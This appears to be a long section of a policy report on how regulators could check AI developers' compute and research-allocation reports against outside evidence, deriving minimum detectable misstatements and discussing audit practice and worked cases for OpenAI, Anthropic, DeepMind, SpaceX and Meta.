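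Outside staff data are more useful for tracking trends than for measuring total headcount. If profiles cover 70% of a company's researchers every quarter, the count will always be 30% too low but the growth rate will be right. If a developer reports that it needs a third fewer researchers because agents have taken over their work, but the profiles show nobody leaving, the checker should ask whether those people left or moved to a team that the developer no longer counts as research.

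### What company accounts reveal about research compute

Financial accounts are the best outside evidence on how a developer divides its compute spending, because companies normally record the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. But accountants choose these categories to measure profit, so the categories don't always match what a compute report needs.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, for example, are audited, but OpenAI didn't file them with regulators. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that they became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. TechSpot gives OpenAI's cost of revenue as $7.5 billion. About 81% of that, or about $6.1 billion, went to Microsoft. Adding the $10.59 billion from the research budget makes $16.7 billion, close to the $16.3 billion of cloud spending that Epoch uses for the same year.

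Research accounts for 64% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft but only half of its compute spending in Epoch's estimate. The payments may include things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents from other companies, so neither figure is clearly wrong. Capital share also depends on which spending figure is used. It is 42% with Epoch's $8 billion and 55% if all $10.59 billion bought compute, so a checker who saw one figure in 2025 and the other in 2026 might mistake the difference for a jump in automation.

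Without a research figure, a checker could subtract the cost of serving customers from the total. Sacra puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, which leaves $7.9 billion of the $16.3 billion total. Subtraction increases the percentage error. If both inputs could be 10% too high or too low, the remainder could be anywhere from $5.4 billion to $10.4 billion, or about 31% either way. Sacra's figure is also higher than the entire cost of revenue in the accounts, possibly because companies can record the cost of serving free users as marketing.

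Google DeepMind doesn't publish its own accounts. The closest substitute is a line in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, called "Alphabet-level activities", which Alphabet describes as mainly shared AI research and development. It grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025. The line also includes philanthropy, some shared legal and personnel costs, and certain fines and settlements, so one large settlement could look like a surge in research spending. It doesn't separate compute from salaries. Epoch calculates that if half of it paid for compute, DeepMind would have had the equivalent of over 1 million H100 chips for research alone, and thinks that may be too high.

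DeepMind also shows why capital share is a poor way to compare developers. Epoch thinks DeepMind pays less than $1 per H100e-hour because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If two developers each used 1 million H100e for research for a year and spent $8 billion on staff and everything else (invented figures), the one paying $2 an hour would have a capital share of 69%, and the one paying $0.90 would have a capital share of 50%.

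Prospectuses, which companies file before selling shares to the public, should be more reliable than leaked accounts because US law punishes false statements in them. SpaceX's prospectus, from May 2026, comes closest to splitting compute by purpose. During 2025, its spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion for research and by $412 million for serving customers, so research accounted for 78% of the increase. But these figures are increases rather than totals, and they exclude GPU depreciation, which rose by another $1.67 billion. SpaceX's AI segment also includes the social network X.

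Anthropic's prospectus followed in October 2026. It gives quarterly compute costs from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charts against revenue. A checker can test the company's total compute against these costs, as with reported cloud spending, but with less doubt about the amount spent. On how the spending was split, Epoch says only that most of Anthropic's compute expenses in 2025 went to research and training. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses about $800 billion of compute commitments, but those are promises to buy capacity in future years.

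The text of a prospectus can be as useful as its numbers. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If a developer with such a plan reported very little compute for self-improvement, a regulator could ask how the report fits with what the company told investors. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public in 2027, which would let outsiders use filed accounts instead of leaked ones.

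### The week OpenAI's chips changed jobs

OpenAI's data on its shift of GPUs away from Astra show most clearly how much can change inside a developer while its total compute stays almost the same. The company restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, 2026, after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

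These three percentages are enough to reconstruct the rest. Call the original Astra allocation 100 units. It lost 59.2 units, and the other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3. Since 50.3 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

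Astra's share of these GPUs fell from 25% to 11%, while the total fell by about 2%. An electricity meter would have shown at most a small dip, easily lost in normal variation and diluted further by other work in the same buildings. Neither chip deliveries nor a cloud bill for reserved capacity would have shown the change. Even a sensor that could tell training from inference would have detected reinforcement learning both before and after it.

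In this case OpenAI published the change. If it had falsely told a regulator that it had restricted Astra, the outside evidence would have looked practically the same.

### Safety, capabilities and self-improvement

A job's purpose is even harder to check than which model it uses. An auditor with access to a job's files can see whether it is training Astra, but may not be able to tell from them whether the training is for safety. For example, reinforcement learning that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful.

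Existing classifications describe what people and machines are doing, but not the purpose of the work. Chan and colleagues divide compute by stage, such as pre-training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and serving customers. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme of over sixty tasks in six categories, including "Build" and "Run", from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Writing code for a safety test and writing code for a more capable model would both count as "Build", so a report on safety compute needs a separate label for purpose.

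Epoch's scheme could also help regulators define "autonomous" work. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task while a human supervises and approves the result. Epoch admits the ratings are quite subjective. A developer near a limit would have reason to choose 4 over 5, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a quick approval counts as supervision.

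Staff numbers give outsiders a rough check on the share of research compute that a developer reports as safety work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research in 2025. Suppose a developer with that much research compute has 2,000 researchers and reports 20% of the compute, or 180,000 H100e, as safety work. If outsiders can find only 100 safety researchers, each would have 1,800 H100e, compared with about 380 for everyone else. A few large safety experiments could explain the difference, but the developer should be able to name them. This check will become weaker as AI agents let each person run more experiments.

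For a cap on self-improvement, such as the one proposed in California, the choice of which compute to count could matter more than any measurement error. If the law counted only the compute that runs the agents, OpenAI's estimated $1.3 billion would be under 3% of its planned $50 billion for 2026. Agents also start experiments on other chips, and including those could make the share many times higher. Including all research compute would make it about half. Outside estimates of total compute are consistent with all of these shares.

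A credible split therefore has to come from records of individual jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies use one automatic classifier to tag the jobs submitted to their clusters and another for their agents' logs. An auditor could then check the tags on a random sample of jobs against the code, the results and the team that requested the work. Each job's chance of being sampled should be proportional to its chip-hours, since a few large runs can use more compute than thousands of small ones. Developers should also have to tag each job before it starts. Otherwise they could wait until the end of the quarter and choose labels that keep them under the cap.

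## How large a misstatement these checks could detect

Only a checker with inside access can sample a developer's jobs. Everyone else has to compare the developer's totals with estimates that could be off by 30% or more. If a report is 20% below such an estimate, either could be wrong. Before starting, a checker should therefore work out the smallest misstatement that the check would flag with a stated probability, at a stated rate of false alarms.

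### Deriving the formula

The method comes from research on social programs. In *Minimum Detectable Effects*, Bloom (1995) asked how much a job training program would have to raise people's earnings for an experiment to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The smallest detectable increase is a multiple of the experiment's standard error, the typical size of its random error. If the standard error is $500, the smallest detectable increase is about $1,250.

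For compute, the standard error has to come from the estimator's 90% interval, such as those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Because Epoch's models mostly multiply their inputs, it makes sense to treat the errors as ratios and assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve (a lognormal distribution). The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{upper end}/\text{lower end})}{3.29}$$

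For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the interval is 1.251 to 2.185 million H100e. That gives a σ of 0.17, or a typical error of about 17%.

Suppose the checker is looking for understatement and will accept a 5% chance of questioning an honest developer. An estimate is more than 1.65σ too high only 5% of the time, so the threshold for investigating should be an estimate 1.65σ above the report. For OpenAI, 1.65σ is a factor of 1.32, so with an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, the checker would question any report below about 1.32 million.

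A developer that understates its compute by exactly this factor has an even chance of passing, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To raise the chance of detection to 80%, the misstatement has to be another 0.84σ larger. Adding 1.65 and 0.84 gives 2.49, and undoing the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\text{true figure}}{\text{reported figure}} = e^{2.49\sigma}$$

For OpenAI, the factor is 1.52. If it had 1.74 million H100e, it could report 1.14 million, leaving out about 600,000, and still have a one in five chance of passing. The same factor applies to overstatement, so a report 52% above the truth would have the same chance of passing.

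Smaller omissions are much more likely to pass:

| Share of OpenAI's compute left out | Chance that the check flags it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 34% | 80% |
| 50% | 99% |

The 6% row corresponds to the hidden cluster in the earlier example of a 20% cap on self-improvement. The check would flag a misstatement of that size only twice as often as it would flag an honest report.

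When an estimate comes with an error factor instead of an interval, raising that factor to the power of 1.5 gives nearly the same detectable ratio. For example, the factor of 1.59 worked out earlier for Google DeepMind gives a ratio of 2.0.

### Choosing the error rates

The 5% and 80% are conventions, and a checker can choose others. These are the results for OpenAI:

| False alarms | Detection | Multiple of σ | Detectable ratio | Share left out |
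|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 3.17 | 1.71 | 42% |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93 | 1.64 | 39% |
| 5% | 80% | 2.49 | 1.52 | 34% |
| 5% | 70% | 2.17 | 1.44 | 31% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 1.33 | 25% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material, generally sets its false alarm rate at around 1%. A compute regulator could probably accept a much higher rate. Five developers reporting every quarter would give it 20 comparisons a year. If everyone is honest, a 20% rate would lead to about four unnecessary inquiries a year, and each one might take no more than a few letters to suppliers.

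These numbers all assume that the checker is looking for a misstatement in only one direction. Bloom recommends this when only one direction would affect the decision, because a test in both directions needs a larger effect to reach the same detection rate. The checker has to choose the direction before opening the report, based on the developer's incentives, because testing each direction at 5% would double the false alarms.

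### The five largest American developers

Epoch AI publishes the intervals in the next table. The detectable ratios are this report's calculations from those intervals, using the formula with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate.

| Developer, end of 2025 | 90% interval (million H100e) | Detectable ratio | Share left out | H100e left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.59–0.79 | 1.2 | 20% | 130,000 |
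| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 | 1.5 | 34% | 600,000 |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 | 1.7 | 42% | 500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 | 2.0 | 50% | 800,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | 0.61–1.64 | 2.1 | 53% | 530,000 |

The last column applies the share to Epoch's central estimate. DeepMind could leave out more compute than SpaceX's lab had in total.

SpaceX's figure looks the most precise largely because Epoch AI's model starts from 554,000 H100e that the company described in its own statements. The remaining uncertainty is about when a second group of chips began running and how much capacity the lab rented elsewhere. Epoch's interval was 551,000 to 700,000 H100e when it launched the data in September, but the top end in its documentation is 12% higher.

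OpenAI's interval extends further below the central estimate than above it because its 1.9 gigawatts might be total power rather than IT power. Treating the two sides separately raises the detectable ratio for an understatement from 1.52 to about 1.56, so the simple formula is good enough.

A bigger problem is that Epoch's intervals may be too narrow, since it chose some of the input ranges by judgment. If the true errors are 1.5 times as large as the intervals imply, the checker's threshold for OpenAI would produce false alarms 14% of the time instead of 5%. Restoring the 5% rate would raise the detectable ratio to 1.9. Errors that large are plausible, since Epoch's early estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was too high by a factor of 1.8. A checker should record how often each estimator's intervals turn out to contain the true value.

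A regulator can also add up all five reports. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined total has a σ of about 0.11. The regulator could then detect a ratio of 1.3, so it would catch all five developers if each left out about a quarter of its compute. Errors that affect several estimates at once, such as a wrong price for Nvidia chips, would weaken this check.

### Why more reports don't add much precision

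Most of the error in compute estimates is systematic, so a checker can't remove it by waiting for more reports. The IAEA separates systematic error, which stays the same across repeated measurements, from random error, which shrinks. Using four quarterly reports instead of one should average out random errors, but if a checker misreads what OpenAI means by a gigawatt, the mistake will be there every quarter.

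Suppose the lasting part of the error has a σ of 0.16 and the part that changes each quarter has a σ of 0.05 (invented figures). Their combined σ is 0.168. Averaging four quarters reduces only the second part, so the combined σ falls to 0.162 and the detectable ratio falls only from 1.52 to 1.50.

Comparing one quarter's report with the next makes changes easier to detect, because the lasting error cancels and leaves a σ of about 0.07. The checker could then detect a sudden omission of 16%. A developer that had left out the same share since its first report would still pass, so the first report deserves the most thorough check.

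### Combining two estimates for OpenAI

A second source of evidence can reduce the error if its own errors have different causes. OpenAI's reported cloud spending implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This estimate has a σ of 0.23, so it could detect a ratio of 1.8 on its own. The power estimate is 1.74 million, with a σ of 0.17.

How much the pair can detect depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one estimate's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if the errors always move together. Physicists often face this question when two experiments measure the same quantity. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, gives the error of the best weighted average. If σ₁ is the smaller error and σ₂ the larger, it works out to

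$$\sigma_{\text{combined}} = \sigma_1\sigma_2 \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}$$

For OpenAI, σ₂ is 1.34 times σ₁, and the results are:

| Correlation | Combined σ | Detectable ratio | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.151 | 1.46 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 1.52 | 34% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate loses nearly all its benefit. At about 0.75 (σ₁ divided by σ₂), it adds nothing.

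The checker can get a rough idea of the correlation by listing the sources of error that affect both estimates. If those have a combined standard deviation of σ_shared, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would require a shared error of about 14%, which is most of the power estimate's total error. One possible source of shared error is the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this compute could be as much as 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and isn't sure whether OpenAI's power figures include it. But the two estimates use quite different conversions, one based on watts per chip and the other on rental prices. For honest errors, a correlation between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable, which puts the detectable ratio between 1.4 and 1.5.

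Assuming a very high correlation as a precaution can understate the uncertainty. At 0.9, the formula gives the spending estimate a weight of −54% and the power estimate 154%. The combined estimate would be 1.80 million H100e, higher than either estimate alone, and its σ would fall to 0.160, as if the second estimate were adding information again. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) warns that assuming full correlation is not truly conservative in this situation. A checker who suspects a high correlation but can't measure it should use only the better estimate.

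The two estimates for 2025 are 6% apart, and independent errors of this size would bring them that close about one time in six. For 2024 the gap is 32%, and independent errors would produce one at least that large about 40% of the time. We therefore can't infer much from either gap about the correlation between the estimates' errors.

The true value may also lie outside the range of 1.64 to 1.74 million. Nisius points out that even when two estimates have independent, unbiased errors, both are too high or both too low half the time, so the true value isn't between them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this happens two thirds of the time. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 and nearly the same ratio between the two errors as in OpenAI's case, it happened 86% of the time.

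### When the developer supplies the evidence

All of this arithmetic assumes that the errors are honest, but both the power and spending figures originated with OpenAI. Its chief financial officer published the power figures to argue that the company's revenue grows in step with its compute (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). The spending figures come from press reports about OpenAI's finances, and its audited accounts give them some support.

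Comparing a compute report with these estimates therefore mainly tests consistency. If OpenAI lowered both its compute report and its published gigawatts by the same factor, the power estimate would fall along with the report. The check would then flag the report only 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest report, however large the omission.

Combining estimates can make this worse. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 64% for power and 36% for spending. Suppose OpenAI understates its gigawatts to match its compute report but can't change its reported spending, because its suppliers and auditor also have those numbers. Only 36% of the understatement, measured in logarithms, would show up in the comparison, so the smallest detectable ratio would rise to 2.6, compared with 1.8 using spending alone. The usual formula gives the most weight to the most precise source, even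 if the developer controls it. A checker who suspects deception should remove any source the developer could have adjusted before combining the rest.

By this standard, the evidence on Anthropic is better than its ratio of 1.7 suggests, because Anthropic could not have adjusted the power figure to match its own report. The figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for OpenAI's investors. OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI widened the interval.

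### From total compute to research compute

Proposed laws are mostly concerned with what developers do with their compute, and each division of the total adds error. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research, based on reported figures. Suppose the true share could have been anywhere from 33% to 67% (an assumed 90% interval). This share has a σ of 0.215, more than the total itself. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

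$$\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.215^2} \approx 0.274$$

The detectable ratio is about 2.0. If OpenAI had reported 450,000 H100e of research compute instead of 900,000, it would have had a one in five chance of passing the checks.

Even if the checker knew the exact number of chips, the uncertain research share alone would leave a ratio of 1.7, so better evidence on the total would hardly help. Better evidence on the split would be more useful, such as audited accounts that separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers.

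### What meters and confirmations would add

A meter on the computing equipment would remove the doubt about what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Errors in IT power account for about 70% of the variance (σ²) in the power estimate. If the checker knew OpenAI's IT capacity exactly, σ would fall to about 0.094 and the detectable ratio to 1.3. Most of the remaining error comes from not knowing which chips the power supplies.

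However, actual power draw varies with the work. In the training measurements described earlier, servers with eight H100s averaged between 4.6 and 7.8 kilowatts. If that range is a fair 90% interval for a whole fleet, converting metered energy into a number of chips raises σ to 0.19 and the detectable ratio to 1.6, which is slightly worse than using OpenAI's own power figure. If logs of how busy the chips were narrowed the estimate of average draw to within 10% either way, the ratio would fall to 1.3.

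Even at 1.6, meter readings would be valuable because the developer doesn't produce them, but they cover only the sites that have a meter. Baker and colleagues note the same limit for compute accounting in general, where a full account of declared work can rule out large undeclared use only within the clusters it covers. A building missing from the checker's list won't affect the readings from the buildings on it.

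Confirmations from cloud providers would be much more precise. No public data show how accurate they would be for an AI developer, but Epoch's estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that has published its own counts, gives a rough indication. The estimate's interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e has a σ of 0.018, which means a detectable ratio of 1.05. If every provider answered this accurately, an omission of only about 4.5% of OpenAI's compute, or 78,000 H100e, would have a one in five chance of passing.

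Partial coverage still helps a lot if the checker can estimate the remainder separately. Suppose providers of 80% of the capacity reply, and the checker estimates the other 20% with OpenAI's current percentage error. The two parts then have errors of 1.4% and 3.4% of the total, which combine to 3.7%. The detectable ratio is 1.10, which corresponds to an omission of about 9%. Subtracting the confirmed chips from a companywide estimate wouldn't work, because the resulting figure for the remaining 20% would contain the companywide estimate's whole error.

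These error margins don't account for false answers. Friar says OpenAI relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now uses several, which limits how much any one of them could hide. If five providers supplied equal amounts and one denied supplying any, the total would be 20% too low. Comparing that total with the power estimate would reveal the error only 37% of the time.

Supplier records help less with Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, which share chips with the rest of their companies. If the checker knew exactly which chips Google owned and which of them were running, the detectable ratio for DeepMind would fall only from 2.0 to 1.8. For Meta's lab, it would fall from 2.1 to about 2.0.

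### What 600,000 unreported chips could do

An omission of 34% may sound tolerable for a rough check. In absolute terms it is about 4% of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. At 35% utilization for 90 days, 600,000 H100e would perform

$$600{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{27} \text{ operations}$$

This is about 320 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 32 times California's threshold of 10²⁶. The chips would pass the EU's threshold in under seven hours and California's in less than three days. If the utilization refers to 16-bit speed, the amount of computation is halved and these times double.

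The comparison matters most for a cap or a pause, when a developer might want to run one forbidden project secretly. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 18,600 H100e, or 1.1% of OpenAI's fleet. Even the confirmations with a detectable ratio of 1.05 could miss enough chips for four such projects at once.

Catching one of them 80% of the time, with 5% false alarms, would require a σ of 0.4%. Nuclear accountants reach that level at some types of plant. The IAEA expects differences between recorded and measured material to have errors ranging from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, at plants where inspectors can weigh and sample the material. A model just above the EU threshold would take a tenth as many chips, so detecting it would require ten times the accuracy, which is beyond any of those plants.

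The IAEA also has a term, "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), for removing nuclear material and letting the loss pass as part of the normal gap between records and measurements. The larger the normal error, the more a country can take this way. A developer could hide a cluster smaller than the checker's error in much the same way.

Nuclear inspectors avoid the problem where they can count items instead of measuring bulk material. A plant that handles powder or liquid always has some gap between recorded and measured amounts, but a storage site for sealed fuel assemblies should have none, and a single missing assembly is grounds for an investigation. Chips can also be counted, so an auditor can check serial numbers to look for individual missing chips, and uncertainty about prices, power and installation delays no longer matters.

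### Detectable misstatements for each reported figure

Training compute is usually easier to estimate than fleet size when the developer has published its inputs, but the test is weaker when it hasn't. If a cloud provider confirms the chip-hours but utilization could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the detectable ratio is 2.3. A developer whose model took 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations would have a one in five chance of passing if it reported 10²⁵. The European Commission's 30% tolerance is much tighter, so regulators can enforce it only with the developer's own records of utilization or of the training data.

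Researcher counts are at least as uncertain. If outside counts are usually within a factor of two, the detectable ratio is 2.9. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties start with headcount and the distribution of compute because public sources exist for both. This is sensible, but an outsider would notice only very large misstatements.

Many figures on AI's role in research have no outside check. OpenAI calls its measurements of agent use preliminary, and an honest error in them would be as hard to detect from outside as a deliberate one. It is also unclear how large an error would have to be to matter. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do. OpenAI has published similar metrics. Neither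 company has proposed a level at which any of these metrics would trigger limits, so a checker can't set a tighter error threshold for figures close to that level.

The table gives each ratio at a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. "None" means that no outside evidence would reveal a misstatement of any size with a known probability.

| Reported figure | Best outside evidence | Smallest detectable ratio |
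|---|---|---|
| Chips a developer rents | Written answers from every cloud provider | About 1.05, if the answers are honest |
| Total compute of SpaceX's AI lab | Company filings and evidence from its sites | 1.2 |
| Chips Google owns | Chip sales | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's total compute | Disclosed power and reported spending | 1.4–1.5, if those figures are honest |
| Anthropic's total compute | OpenAI's memo and evidence from Amazon's sites | 1.7 |
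| IT power of one data center | Cooling equipment in satellite images | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind's total compute | Chip sales and Google's statements on allocation | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's research compute | Estimated total and reported research spending | 2.0 |
| Total compute of Meta's AI lab | Chip sales and analysts' estimates of allocation | 2.1 |
| Training compute of one model | Confirmed chip-hours and typical utilization | 2.3 |
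| Number of researchers | Professional profiles and company accounts | 2.9 |
| Spending on AI agents | The research compute budget | About 20 for overstatement, none for understatement |
| Running time of agents per human workday | None | None |
| Agents' success rate on researchers' tasks | None | None |
| Share of AI output that a human examined | None | None |
| Division of GPUs between models | None | None |
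| Compute for safety, capabilities or self-improvement | None | None |

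## What to do when a report and the outside evidence disagree

When a reported figure differs from the expectation by more than the investigation threshold, the checker has to find out why, and the mistake may well be the checker's own. It makes sense to start with the steps that cost the developer nothing:

1. Recheck the expectation.
2. List the innocent causes that could produce a difference in this direction, with the size of each.
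3. Split the figure by site and month to see where the difference lies.
4. Ask the developer for an explanation, and test the answer with evidence from someone else.
5. Go to detailed records, or report the difference as unresolved.

In the first step, the checker should go through every input, including those that could make the difference larger. If the checker stops as soon as correcting one error brings the two figures together, they may miss a second error whose correction would make the figures differ again.

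### Innocent causes and the patterns they leave

Most of the ranges below come from Epoch AI's work on developers' compute:

| Innocent cause | Size | Pattern by site and month |
|---|---|---|
| One side means IT power, the other total power | A factor of 1.1 to 1.7 | Every site differs, every month |
| Only one side counts models that cloud partners run | 10–25% | Only those partners' sites differ |
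| Chips delivered but not yet running | Half a quarter to two quarters of deliveries (12–45% of Google's chips at the end of 2025) | New sites differ, and each batch appears within about two quarters |
| Wrong mix of chips | 15–20% for a whole fleet, up to a factor of 1.8 at one site | Sites with the newest or oldest chips differ most |
| 8-bit operations against 16-bit operations | A factor of 2 | Every site differs by the same factor |
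| Only one side counts repeated calculations | Up to a third of a training run | Chip-hours match but operations don't |
| A year's average against its last day | A factor of about 1.7 for OpenAI's power in 2025 | The difference shrinks when growth slows |

These causes can multiply. A PUE of 1.2, a 15% disagreement over partners and a fleet with 25% more chips delivered than running would together make the report and the outside estimate differ by a factor of 1.7, with nobody at fault. That is more than the smallest misstatement a checker could reliably detect in OpenAI's total.

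A long enough list of possible causes could explain away almost any gap between a report and the outside evidence. *Analytical Procedures* (Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues, 2019) mentions research from outside accounting suggesting that people who generate many explanations can become more biased in their judgment. The checker should subtract from the gap only the amount that evidence supports for each cause, and ignore any cause that would widen the gap.

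Splitting the total by site is the quickest way to narrow down the possible causes. Suppose a developer reports 1,000,000 H100e, but the checker expected 1,500,000, spread equally over five sites. If the reported figure is a third below the expected one at every site, the likely cause is a difference in definitions. For example, the checker may have counted total facility power while the developer counted only the power used by IT equipment, at a PUE of 1.5. If three sites match and the other two account for the whole difference, a definition can't be the cause. The chips at those two sites may be waiting for power, or the developer may have left them out.

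### Anthropic's spending and power in 2025

Two pieces of outside evidence can also disagree, as in the earlier comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but OpenAI said in its memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, or 74% of OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic therefore seems to have had 1.77 times as much capacity per dollar of cloud spending as OpenAI.

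Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much of the gap each possible explanation accounts for, but its other data make a rough calculation possible.

The spending figures cover a whole year but the capacity figures are for its last day, so growth during the year affects the comparison. OpenAI grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, an average of 1.13 if growth was steadily exponential. Anthropic's 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 would have needed about 0.33 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. If Anthropic also grew exponentially, from there to 1.4 gigawatts, it averaged 0.74. That is 65% of OpenAI's average, compared with 74% at year-end, so Anthropic's faster growth explains a factor of 1.13 in the disagreement.

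Growth concentrated late in the year could explain more of the gap. It could explain the whole gap by itself only if nearly all of Anthropic's new capacity started at once in mid-November.

Efficiency explains a little of the difference in cost per megawatt. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's fleet provides 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt and OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips about 945. If developers pay for compute rather than power, a megawatt of Anthropic's chips should cost about 8% less.

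That leaves a factor of 1.44, which would mean Anthropic paid about 30% less per H100e than OpenAI. This is plausible, because the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. However, Amazon's Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, and cloud companies don't have to pass on their savings.

The companies account differently for models that cloud partners run, but this doesn't explain the gap. The chips running those models make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Removing them from Anthropic's bill alone would lower it to 38% of OpenAI's and widen the gap. Removing them from both the bill and the power figure would leave the gap unchanged.

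The definition of power could matter much more. If OpenAI's memo gave total power for Anthropic but IT power for OpenAI, a PUE of 1.2 would reduce the 74% to 61%. A PUE of 1.7 would reduce it to 43% and almost completely close the gap, but a PUE that high would be very inefficient for a large new data center.

| Explanation | Factor it could explain, out of 1.77 | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
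| Faster but steady growth | 1.13 | Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2024 |
| Growth late in the year | All of it, in an extreme case | Monthly bills, dated images of Amazon's campuses |
| Less compute per megawatt | 1.09 | Number of chips of each type |
| Lower prices | 1.44, after steady growth and efficiency | Prices per chip-hour in the contracts |
| Total power against IT power | 1.1–1.7 | How OpenAI made the estimate in its memo |
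| Models run by cloud partners | None | A separate line in the providers' confirmations |

Late growth and lower prices imply different compute bills for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If late growth explains everything, Anthropic pays OpenAI's price of about $14.5 billion a year per gigawatt, and its 1.4 gigawatts would have cost at least $5.1 billion that quarter. If growth was steady and prices were lower, the same capacity would have cost about $3.2 billion, plus the cost of any capacity added during the quarter. A bill well below $5 billion would rule out late growth as the only explanation, while a higher bill could fit either explanation. Anthropic's prospectus gives quarterly compute costs, so a checker can make this comparison without inside access.

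Evidence from the sites supports the higher capacity. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have had about 730,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone, and it also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. The reported spending could still be accurate if Anthropic paid less than OpenAI for the same amount of compute.

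### Asking the developer

When the checker can't find the cause, the developer often can. The danger is that its answer sounds good enough to end the inquiry.

Hirst and Koonce (1996) interviewed auditors at each of the six largest accounting firms about how they handle unexpected differences. According to the encyclopedia article *Analytical Procedures*, they found that where auditors got an explanation usually depended on the type of procedure. Bedard and Maroney (1997), in *Auditors' Use of Inconsistent Evidence*, cite research showing that people have trouble using evidence that contradicts a proposed explanation, and so may accept a false one.

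Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy gave 67 practicing auditors a hypothetical client with a large unexpected change in its accounts and an explanation from its managers. They varied how much evidence supported the explanation and whether the managers had an explicit incentive to misstate the results. Their summary, *Analytical Procedures and Audit Planning Decisions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001), reports that when the explanation had little support and the managers had no explicit incentive, only 25% of the auditors revised their plans to deal with the extra risk. When the explanation had equally little support but the managers had an explicit incentive, still only 56% planned more tests.

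The experiment is old and was about planning an audit, a stage when auditors can expect to do other tests later. A compute check may have no later tests, so accepting a weak answer would do more harm.

A manager's confidence can also influence auditors. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors eyes* describes an experiment in which confident managers led auditors to do fewer and less reliable tests, but only at high-risk companies. Putting questions and answers in writing would reduce this influence.

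Who built the expectation also matters. In an experiment by Brazel and colleagues, described in AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, auditors worked with a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had built the analysis themselves, 54% said it needed more work and went to their boss or the company's managers, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. A regulator that hands a spreadsheet from one team to the next each quarter should probably have the new team rebuild it.

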